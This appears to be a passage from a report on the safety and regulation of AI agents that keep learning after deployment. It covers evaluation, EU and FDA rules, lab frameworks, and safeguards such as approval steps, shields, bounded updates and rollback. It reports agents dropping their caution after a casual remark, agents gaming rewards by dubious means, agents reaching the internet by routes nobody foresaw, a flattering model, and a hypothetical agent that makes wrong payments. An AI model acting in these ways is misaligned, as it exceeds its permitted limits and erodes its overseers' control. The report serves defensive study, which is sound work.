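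The initiative suggests checking the inside of the model as well as its behaviour. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after each batch of updates whether those features were still there. Checking 50 features would be much quicker than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding these features assume a fixed model, and nobody has a mature way to track them as training continues.

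### Testing where an agent's experience leads

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, accept that nobody can test a general-purpose agent after every change. They propose testing how the agent changes with experience. They describe an agent's output y to an input x as a draw from

p(y | z, x),

where z is the agent's internal state, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system without memory, z never changes. In a learning system, each interaction can change z, so the same question may get a different answer next month.

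The agent's full state is too large to evaluate directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it as a behavioural profile. The profile covers what the agent can do, such as planning a long task, and what it tends to do, such as refusing dangerous requests. A normal pre-release evaluation measures the profile once. Pacchiardi et al. want evaluators to measure its trajectory, meaning how it changes over time.

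Before release, evaluators would put copies of the agent through long simulated histories in a sandbox. They could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose some of its own tasks. At regular intervals they would pause learning and run ordinary safety tests. The results would show how often normal use leads to dangerous behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.

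After release, a predictive monitor would take over. This model, trained on the sandbox histories, would forecast how an agent's profile will change, given its current state and upcoming inputs. It could warn the developer before the agent became dangerous. The only example the researchers cite predicts how a model's behaviour changes within a single context, which is much easier than forecasting months of learning.

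They don't estimate the cost. For example, 100 simulated histories with 20 pauses each and 3,000 tests per pause would need 6 million tests, plus the computing time to simulate the histories. That is expensive, but far cheaper than testing a million personal assistants every day. However, 100 histories can easily miss rare dangerous ones. If one user in 1,000 leads the agent into dangerous behaviour, there is a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 histories will include such a user, although a million real users would include about 1,000 of them.

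Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge more basic obstacles. One is that an agent's development may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow until prediction fails. If a difference doubled with every session, an error of one part in 1,000 would become as large as the quantity itself after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three sessions.

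Agents may also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, depending on their early experience. For example, an agent that has stopped asking for confirmation may keep recording tasks that went well without it, which strengthens the habit. Evaluators may miss a bad pattern if none of the histories they test in the sandbox leads to it, so even many good results don't prove that no bad pattern exists.

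No experiment has yet shown how serious these obstacles are. Earlier results suggest that even modest versions of the proposal would be useful, since the Princeton researchers needed only two sessions to find that a harmless remark could remove an agent's caution. But the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied changed suddenly after a long stable period, so an evaluator who stopped too early would have missed the change.

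### When safety training is no longer the last change

Safety training comes near the end of a language model's development. If the developer then freezes the weights, ordinary use cannot overwrite it.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the series by Subramani and colleagues, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning would remove it. The post credits Samuel Knoche with raising a similar concern in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*.

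In effect, deployment becomes another stage of training, with a different goal. During normal training, a developer can leave out tasks that might teach bad habits. After release, the agent learns from whatever work its users give it, and it may be rewarded for getting good results by dubious means. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours.

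Continual learning also weakens the precaution of removing dangerous information from a model's pretraining text, because an agent that keeps learning may find the same information later. A filter on new experience would help, but an attacker could present the material one harmless-looking piece at a time. Filtering is easier for today's fine-tuning services, which can inspect the whole dataset at once.

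Testers can write an artificial memory as long as one an agent would build up over several months. But it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real memory, where a decision in March affects what the agent learns in April.

One answer is to make safety training the last change to the model again. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a company could update a model from live use, as Cursor does, and add a little training in good character before each daily release. Nobody has shown that this works. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into training on user feedback, and this made their chatbot look safer than it was. But they didn't put those examples last, so their experiment doesn't directly test this suggestion.

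The argument also has limits. An agent that learns quickly could learn corrections quickly, so a developer might fix a newly discovered fault within hours. If the agent stores what it learns as readable text, a monitor can inspect the notes as well as the agent's actions. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents to the public if the agents' updates are both unlimited and unreadable, unless competitors' versions turn out to be much more capable.

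### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as certain medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements.

If a high-risk system keeps learning, Article 15(4) requires its provider to design it to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The provider must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. This would apply to a recruiting agent that learns from which applicants succeed in their jobs. The agent gets results only for people it recommended, so it may never get evidence that contradicts an early bias against one group.

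This rule concerns harm from what a system learns, and doesn't directly cover harm the system causes while exploring, such as when an agent deletes records while testing an unfamiliar command. Article 15(4) also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. That might cover such an accident, but the article sets no specific limit on exploration.

Under another provision, the usual trigger for a new assessment is a "substantial modification" to the system. Under Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes that a learning system makes to itself don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the first assessment must also have covered them.

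This suits a system whose changes are narrow, such as one that adjusts a medical risk score to new patients. For a general agent, the provider would have to describe in advance what it might learn from thousands of different users. Under Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, the exception covers only changes that the provider has determined and assessed, so a vague statement that the agent will improve with use shouldn't be enough.

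*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which it is unclear whether retraining counts as a substantial modification. A retailer regularly retrains its recruiting system on the last 12 months of applications. The data is of the same kind as before, but the system may become slightly better for some groups of people and worse for others. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated. A broader assessment takes more work at first but may avoid repeated assessments later, so providers have a strategic reason to choose its scope carefully.

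Another of Schnurr's examples shows why approving each change separately may not be enough. A hospital uses AI systems from different companies. One estimates the risk of surgery, and two others use its score to suggest doses of anaesthetic and set alarm thresholds. The first system's maker updates it in a way its approved plan allows, and the scores for elderly patients improve. But the other two systems were designed around the old scores, so they may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

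General-purpose assistants raise a more basic problem, because they usually have no conformity assessment to compare a later version against. A company that turns one into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. But Schnurr doubts that the rules fit an agent that starts doing high-risk work nobody deployed it to do. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on modifications. Most of the coding and email agents in the earlier experiments would probably not count as high-risk.

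The EU AI Act requires monitoring after sale as well as assessment before it. A recital describes this monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties could bring a harmful trial to the authorities' attention, but only after it had happened.

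The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The EU postponed their 2 August 2026 start date in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in setting up national oversight bodies.

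### Change plans for American medical devices

The United States has a similar rule for medical devices. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again each time.

The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends that a plan for changing a device describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol should explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. The device must keep its intended use.

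An early example is Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to take usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, along with a plan for future changes to the software. The task is narrow, and specialists can judge whether the pictures are good enough, so the manufacturer has a clear standard for testing an update.

For a learning agent, this approach would require the developer to state which changes are acceptable and which tests each new version must pass. That could work for a coding assistant with a few updates a day. It would be much harder for an agent that changes separately for every user, and the developer would also need to decide whether a new memory counts as a change to the product. Vokinger and others called for monitoring adaptive medical devices after approval and running standard tests on them as they learn. Pacchiardi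 and colleagues cite this work but doubt that evaluators could test a general-purpose agent so thoroughly at every step.

A change plan also controls which version reaches patients, but not which actions that version tries with a particular patient. An approved version could still harm a patient by trying an action with an uncertain outcome. The rules cover only medical devices, so they don't apply to an agent that manages somebody's email or a company's servers.

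### Developers' own rules and legal responsibility

The developers of the most capable models have their own safety frameworks. These focus on assessing and reducing risks before deployment, according to *Position*, a 2026 AI governance paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. The researchers warn that continual learning could make a safe model unsafe, either because users manipulate it or it loses its safety training. They suggest that evaluation could continue after release, but say much depends on how companies implement continual learning.

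Some frameworks have included triggers for new tests. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training resources and efficiency, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these thresholds show how they thought about updates at the time rather than what they must do now. A model updated every five hours would go through about 440 versions in Google DeepMind's three-month interval.

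OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered a small update if it brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covered major changes in how people could use a model if they meant an earlier safety report no longer applied. A trigger based on capability can miss CodeBot's second problem, since a model can refuse less often without becoming more capable.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 select models by the computing power used in training, as a rough guide to capability. If models gain abilities from their users after release, the original amount of training becomes a worse guide to which models need regulation.

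Continual learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a model's behavior. Wilf-Townsend imagines a case in which a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent, over months of use, unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against some clients. The agent caused the change but may be unable to detect it, while the developer has the expertise to detect it but no longer controls what the model learns.

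## Proposals for letting deployed agents learn safely

Tests and laws work poorly for an agent that changes, so the simplest safeguard would be to keep agents frozen. Parnian Behdin, Kevin Roice and Golnaz Mesbahi reject this in *Position* (2026), which argues for continual learning in deployed systems.

### The case against freezing

Behdin and her co-authors identify four ways in which an agent's situation changes after release:

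- The agent's own actions change it. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of video alters what its users like.
- Outside conditions change. Demand varies with the season, machines wear out and markets shift.
- People change their goals for the agent, for example when a regulator adds a safety rule.
- New situations arise that training didn't cover, because the world is more complex than any agent can represent. The most dangerous are rare disasters that the agent may treat as impossible.

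The argument covers only "measurable deployment", in which the agent can't master its environment but still receives a trustworthy reward. This excludes a program that plays perfect checkers, which doesn't need to learn any more.

They illustrate the argument with a simulated pendulum, which an agent has to swing upright and balance while rust makes the joint stiffer. One agent learned throughout the 250,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved copies without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting one, they fell behind because they had never learned to push hard enough. The pattern held across 30 runs, but the gap presumably depends on how fast the rust grows between copies. The experiment also doesn't test safety, since a falling pendulum hurts nobody.

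Their evidence from the ride-hailing company Lyft is more practical. In 2021 Lyft began using online reinforcement learning to decide which driver to send to each passenger. Each decision moves a driver, which changes the options for the next passenger. The system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. This shows that live learning can be valuable, but it is weak evidence about whether live learning is safe when mistakes are irreversible, because a bad match usually delays someone by only a few minutes.

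### The reply

Behdin and her co-authors argue that a frozen policy isn't a safer alternative, because it either deteriorates or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. The best reply is that regular intervention, such as periodic retraining, is a reasonable plan. Behdin and her co-authors accept that periodic retraining is a form of learning, but they object that people decide when and how to do it, which limits the agent to what those people know. But retraining at set points also gives people a chance to test the new version, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update.

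Rare disasters also support the reply more than the original argument. An agent that learns from live rewards has no direct evidence about a disaster until it experiences one, while an engineer who has read about a similar accident elsewhere can add a rule beforehand.

The condition that rewards be trustworthy is also hard to meet. The paper's examples of reliable feedback are clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions, all of which can rise while users come to harm. An article in Lawfare also warns that training after deployment could bring back a bias or behaviour that a developer had removed.

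The case for live learning is therefore strongest where conditions change quickly, feedback is accurate and mistakes do little harm. Elsewhere, a better default is a frozen model that can look up current information and that the developer regularly replaces with a tested version. But companies have good commercial reasons to let agents learn anyway, so it matters how well the proposed safeguards work.

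### Asking before acting

The most direct way to limit harm from a trial is to require a person's approval before any irreversible action. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend separating the ability to write about an action from the authority to carry it out. For example, a support agent could draft a message explaining a refund but need a separate check before issuing the refund.

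Approval takes time, so the operator has to choose which actions deserve it. Abbas and her co-authors give a formula for the expected cost of a request:

c + q_r c_r + q_h c_h + Σ p_k L_k

Here c is the cost of the first answer. The next two terms cover a retry and a human review, each with its own probability and cost. The sum is over failure types k, each with probability p_k and damage L_k.

Suppose a review costs £2 and catches 90 per cent of wrong payments. If each wrong payment loses £5,000, review is worthwhile when more than about one payment in 2,250 is wrong. If each loses £50, more than about 4.4 per cent of payments must be wrong for review to be worthwhile. These thresholds depend on the reviewer paying attention. Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that both experts and novices rely too heavily on automated suggestions. If a tired reviewer catches only 20 per cent of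 the errors, the threshold for the £5,000 payments rises to one in 500.

The formula could also justify harming people who are cheap to compensate, so Abbas and her co-authors count damage to everyone affected, including bystanders. For harms that can't defensibly be priced, such as a severe medical error, they set a maximum probability that applies however large the benefit. Because the operator has an interest in loose limits, Abbas and her co-authors want outsiders to help choose them.

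Software outside the agent should enforce the approval step. An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval may stop asking after a user's casual remark, as the Princeton experiments showed.

### Trying it in simulation first

An agent can make its riskiest attempts in a simulation, where failures waste only computing time. *Position* also recommends changing the simulated conditions, for example by altering the reward or distorting what the agent observes, to test how it copes with change before customers use it.

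Robotics shows the limits of this approach. Simulators get friction, wear, lighting and delays slightly wrong, and policies that work in simulation often fail on real machines. Better methods have reduced the real attempts needed to learn a grasping task from 580,000 to 5,000, but have not eliminated them. For a language-model agent, the hardest part to simulate is often a person, as Cursor found. For example, a simulated supplier will commit only the kinds of fraud its designer has thought of.

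### Constrained and shielded exploration

Reinforcement-learning researchers have developed methods that let an agent explore within limits. Constrained exploration uses the limit on expected cost described earlier. With reward R, cost C and limit d, the agent's task is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The limit applies to an average, so a limit of one damaging action in 10,000 still allows 100 in a million. The agent must also estimate how damaging each action is, and if it learns this by trying them, it may exceed the limit in the process.

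Shielding is stricter. A shield is a separate program that removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices before it acts. To build one, engineers write down a safety rule and a model of what each action could lead to. The program then works out the set W of situations from which the agent can always continue to obey the rule. It starts with every situation that obeys the rule now, removes those in which no available action is certain to keep the agent inside the set, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. In situation s, the shield permits

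A(s) = {a : every possible next situation is in W}.

For example, suppose an agent must never overdraw a company's account. On Wednesday the account holds £10,000. Wages of £6,000 will leave it on Friday, and no income is certain before then. A £5,000 payment wouldn't break the rule on Wednesday, but unless money came in, the account would be £1,000 overdrawn on Friday whatever the agent did next. The shield therefore blocks any payment above £4,000. The agent can still experiment with smaller payments, such as paying a supplier early to see whether it offers a discount.

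A shield suits a learning agent because it doesn't depend on the policy, so it blocks the same actions even as the agent's weights and notes change. Its guarantee fails if the model of possible outcomes is incomplete, for example because the engineers forgot a direct debit. A shield also can't enforce a rule that software can't check, such as a ban on misleading customers, and it controls only the actions that pass through it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet by routes that their developers hadn't foreseen.

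Researchers have tested shields mainly in games, small simulated worlds and simulated robots. Operators of language-model agents often use simpler filters, such as a list of forbidden commands, but these usually check only the current action, not its unavoidable consequences. It is unclear how well a full shield would work for an agent that browses the web or writes its own programs, because nobody can list everything those actions might lead to. A shield is much more practical for a narrow ability such as making payments.

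### A provable limit on updates

None of these measures prevents an agent from learning the wrong thing. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) proposes a mathematical limit on how far training can change a model's behaviour.

They start with a model that already meets some requirement, such as 90 per cent accuracy on a task. They then look for a region of weights around the current ones in which every possible model meets it. If φ measures failure and δ is the highest acceptable average, every set of weights θ′ in the region T must satisfy

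E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ,

where x is an input and y the correct answer. After that, the developer can train the model with any method and any data, even data from an attacker. If the new weights fall outside T, the system moves them to the nearest point inside it.

In practice the region is a box that gives every weight a lower and an upper limit. For example, a tiny model might flag an invoice as suspicious if w₁ + 2w₂ is above zero. Both weights are 1, so the score is 3. If each weight may vary between 0.5 and 1.5, the lowest possible score is 1.5, so the model will flag the invoice for any weights in the box. A harmful update that changed the weights to 1.2 and −1 would lower the score to −0.8, and the model would no longer flag the invoice. The system prevents this by raising the second weight to its lower limit of 0.5, which gives a score of 2.2, so the model still flags the invoice.

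For a real network, the method calculates the worst possible output anywhere in the box for each test example. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally. An optimiser then enlarges the box as far as the requirement allows, to leave the model room to learn.

The guarantee holds only if the test examples are independent samples of the original task and the measure of failure has fixed upper and lower limits. The developer must also leave a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. The worst model in the box must therefore score at least 93.9 per cent on the sample to guarantee 90 per cent accuracy. By the same formula, a guarantee that failures stay below 0.1 per cent would need about 1.5 million examples, even if no model in the box failed on any of them.

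The guarantee also covers only the old task, but the reason to let a model keep learning is that its task changes. A model could keep its certified accuracy on last year's invoices and fail on a new kind of fraud. Because the guarantee is for average accuracy, the permitted errors could also all fall on one group of customers.

The experiments used much smaller systems than today's agents. One was a network with two small convolutional layers that recognised handwritten digits. For photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only a classifier on top of features from ResNet18, a standard image model. For language, they trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech or sentiment from text that a frozen commercial model had converted into numbers. The method often matched ordinary techniques for preventing forgetting and also provided a guarantee. But nobody has used it to limit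 changes throughout the weights of a language model that acts as an agent.

Network size is a serious obstacle because the worst-case calculation becomes more pessimistic as networks get deeper, and the early layers may get almost no room to change. Even in the small digit network, a safe region could leave little room for learning. After a first task, the basic method reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the next. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used sample data from the next task to choose which weights could move, but a deployed agent often won't know what it will need to learn next.

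### Small patches and repeated safety training

A developer can also limit an update by leaving the original weights unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) repair a released model by placing a short learned prefix before every input. The prefix consists of 50 "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were words. It adds 0.003 per cent to the parameter count of Llama-2-7B.

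Arif and colleagues patch a model by training a prefix that makes it answer more like a safer model. They first train the patched model to imitate the safer model's answers, then to prefer them to the original model's. The patches reduced toxic language and gender bias, with results close to those of the safer models, while a plain instruction to be safe had little effect. They also report safety gains comparable to those of LoRA adapters about 200 times larger.

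Such a patch is easy to distribute and remove, which makes it useful for fixing a known fault between releases. But it needs a safer model to imitate, and the tests measured only the text that models wrote, not the actions of agents. The tests also used models with fixed weights. If the weights kept changing, the developer might have to retrain the patch, because it was fitted to the old weights.

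*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating safety training before each new release. This would keep the safety training current as the weights change, but nobody has shown that it removes bad habits rather than just hiding them.

### Staged release and rollback

If a bad update passes these checks, a staged release limits how many people it reaches. Suppose an update causes harm in one of every 10,000 actions, and the service takes a million actions a day. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 100 harmful actions on the first day, while releasing it to 1 per cent of users would cause about one. The smaller release also provides less evidence. It has a 37 per cent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of causing no harm in its 10,000 actions that day, in which case the developer may release the update to everyone.

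Before its global launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live use. This design suits a system whose decisions affect one another. If Lyft had split passengers between an old and a new policy, both groups would have drawn on the same drivers, and each policy would have distorted the other's results. *Position* recommends continuing such checks while the agent learns and keeping a fallback policy ready in case the agent behaves unexpectedly.

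To decide when to go back, the operator needs to notice that something has changed. Abbas and her co-authors suggest running consecutive versions on the same requests and measuring how often the type of outcome differs:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

The outcome g could be to answer, decline, ask a person or authorise an action. If the outcome changes for 12 of 1,000 requests, D is 1.2 per cent, and a reviewer can read those 12 cases. D misses changes within one type of outcome, so an agent that used to authorise the right payment and now authorises the wrong one would count as unchanged.

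Rollback restores the agent's earlier weights or memory but doesn't undo its actions. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but couldn't take back the advice the model had already given. Rollback also discards everything useful the agent learned after the checkpoint. Staged release works poorly when every customer's agent learns separately, because there is no common version to try on a small group.

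### Notes first, weights later

Much of what an agent learns at work doesn't need to go into its weights. Abbas and colleagues propose two kinds of storage that work at different speeds, by analogy with a theory of how the brain forms memories. Recent facts, user preferences and the state of current tasks would go into an external memory, where a person can correct or delete them. Only patterns that prove stable would later be trained into the weights. These weight updates would be less frequent, and regression tests would check that older abilities still work.

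Rules for the memory would sit between the two. They would limit what the agent may write and require every note to have a scope, origin and expiry date, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend. The operator would also test whether deletion works and whether an attacker can extract private information.

The proposal is sensible, but Abbas and her co-authors report no experiments. Its main weakness is that a stable lesson may still be wrong. If the system treats a lesson's survival as evidence that the lesson is good, it could move a note about skipping checks into the weights just because the note had caused no trouble on routine tasks. A better test for moving a lesson into the weights would measure how it performs in cases where it should not apply.

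The system would also need to record which notes contributed to each weight update. Otherwise, the agent could keep acting on a note after a user had deleted it.

### Whether readable memory is safer

Subramani and colleagues prefer updates that are bounded and interpretable. Bounds prevent experience from changing an agent without limit, and interpretable updates are among the tools they say might make changes in an agent's goals easier to steer. They also worry that shared memories or weights could spread undesirable goals between copies of an agent. The spread of goals is speculative, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did spread false beliefs through a shared message board.

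The argument for readable memory is that a person can inspect a note before it does harm. The Princeton experiments weaken this argument because the wording of a permission note poorly predicted what agents did with it.

Deleting notes is still useful, however. In the same experiments, the weights never changed, and models that acted recklessly with their notes were mostly careful without them. An operator can therefore run the agent with and without a note, and delete the note if the agent behaves worse with it. This works even if nobody can tell from the text why the note is harmful. The operator also has to find any later notes that the harmful one influenced.

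An operator can delete what an agent has learned without being able to read it, for example by removing a LoRA adapter. But one adapter may hold thousands of lessons, and removing it deletes them all. If the agent stores each lesson in a separate note, the operator can usually delete one and keep the rest.

The main argument against relying only on notes is that some skills may need weight updates, because they depend on many related details that a model handles poorly when it has to reread them each time. That is a good reason to update weights for those skills, but a user's preferences or a supplier's address are safer in separate notes, mainly because notes are easy to remove.

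### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical agent that handles a building company's invoices shows how the safeguards work together. It compares each invoice with the purchase order, schedules payment and keeps notes between sessions. A person must approve payments above £10,000. A shield blocks payments to bank accounts the company hasn't verified.

The agent receives a fraudulent invoice for £40,000 that appears to come from a familiar supplier. It gives new bank details and offers a discount for payment that day. The agent has never paid a changed account so quickly, and it decides to try. The manager might approve the payment, since the name and amount look right, but the shield blocks it until somebody phones the supplier on the number already on file.

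The second problem is that an agent can learn a bad lesson from a harmless instruction and cause harm later. A manager tells the agent not to bother matching the cleaner's small monthly bills to purchase orders. The agent pays them correctly, but notes that the manager doesn't want invoices matched. Three weeks later a roofing firm accidentally sends the same £9,000 invoice twice, and the agent pays both.

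| Safeguard | Fraudulent invoice | Duplicate invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above £10,000 | May stop it, if the manager is careful | No effect, because the amount is too small |
| Shield against unverified accounts | Stops it | No effect, because the roofer's account is verified |
| Simulation | Helps if the designer included this fraud | Helps if the test includes the agent's note |
| Limit on weight updates | No effect | No effect while the lesson is only in a note |
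| Note limited to the cleaner's bills | No effect | Prevents it, if the agent respects the limit |
| Replaying old invoices after each new note | No effect | Can reveal the lesson before it does harm |
| Deleting the note | No effect | Prevents repeats but doesn't recover the £9,000 |

Replaying old invoices is the most useful check on the lesson. If the agent referred 60 of 1,000 past invoices to a person before the lesson and refers only 25 of those 60 after it, at least 35 outcomes have changed. A reviewer can examine those cases, trace the changes to the note and delete it. If the lesson had already been trained into the weights, the company would have to return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain the model.

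A bad lesson could still disable the protection against bad trials. If the agent can add accounts to the verified list, a note that this supplier's changes are always genuine could lead it to add the fraudster's account, and the shield would then allow the payment. The company should keep the list where the agent can't change it.
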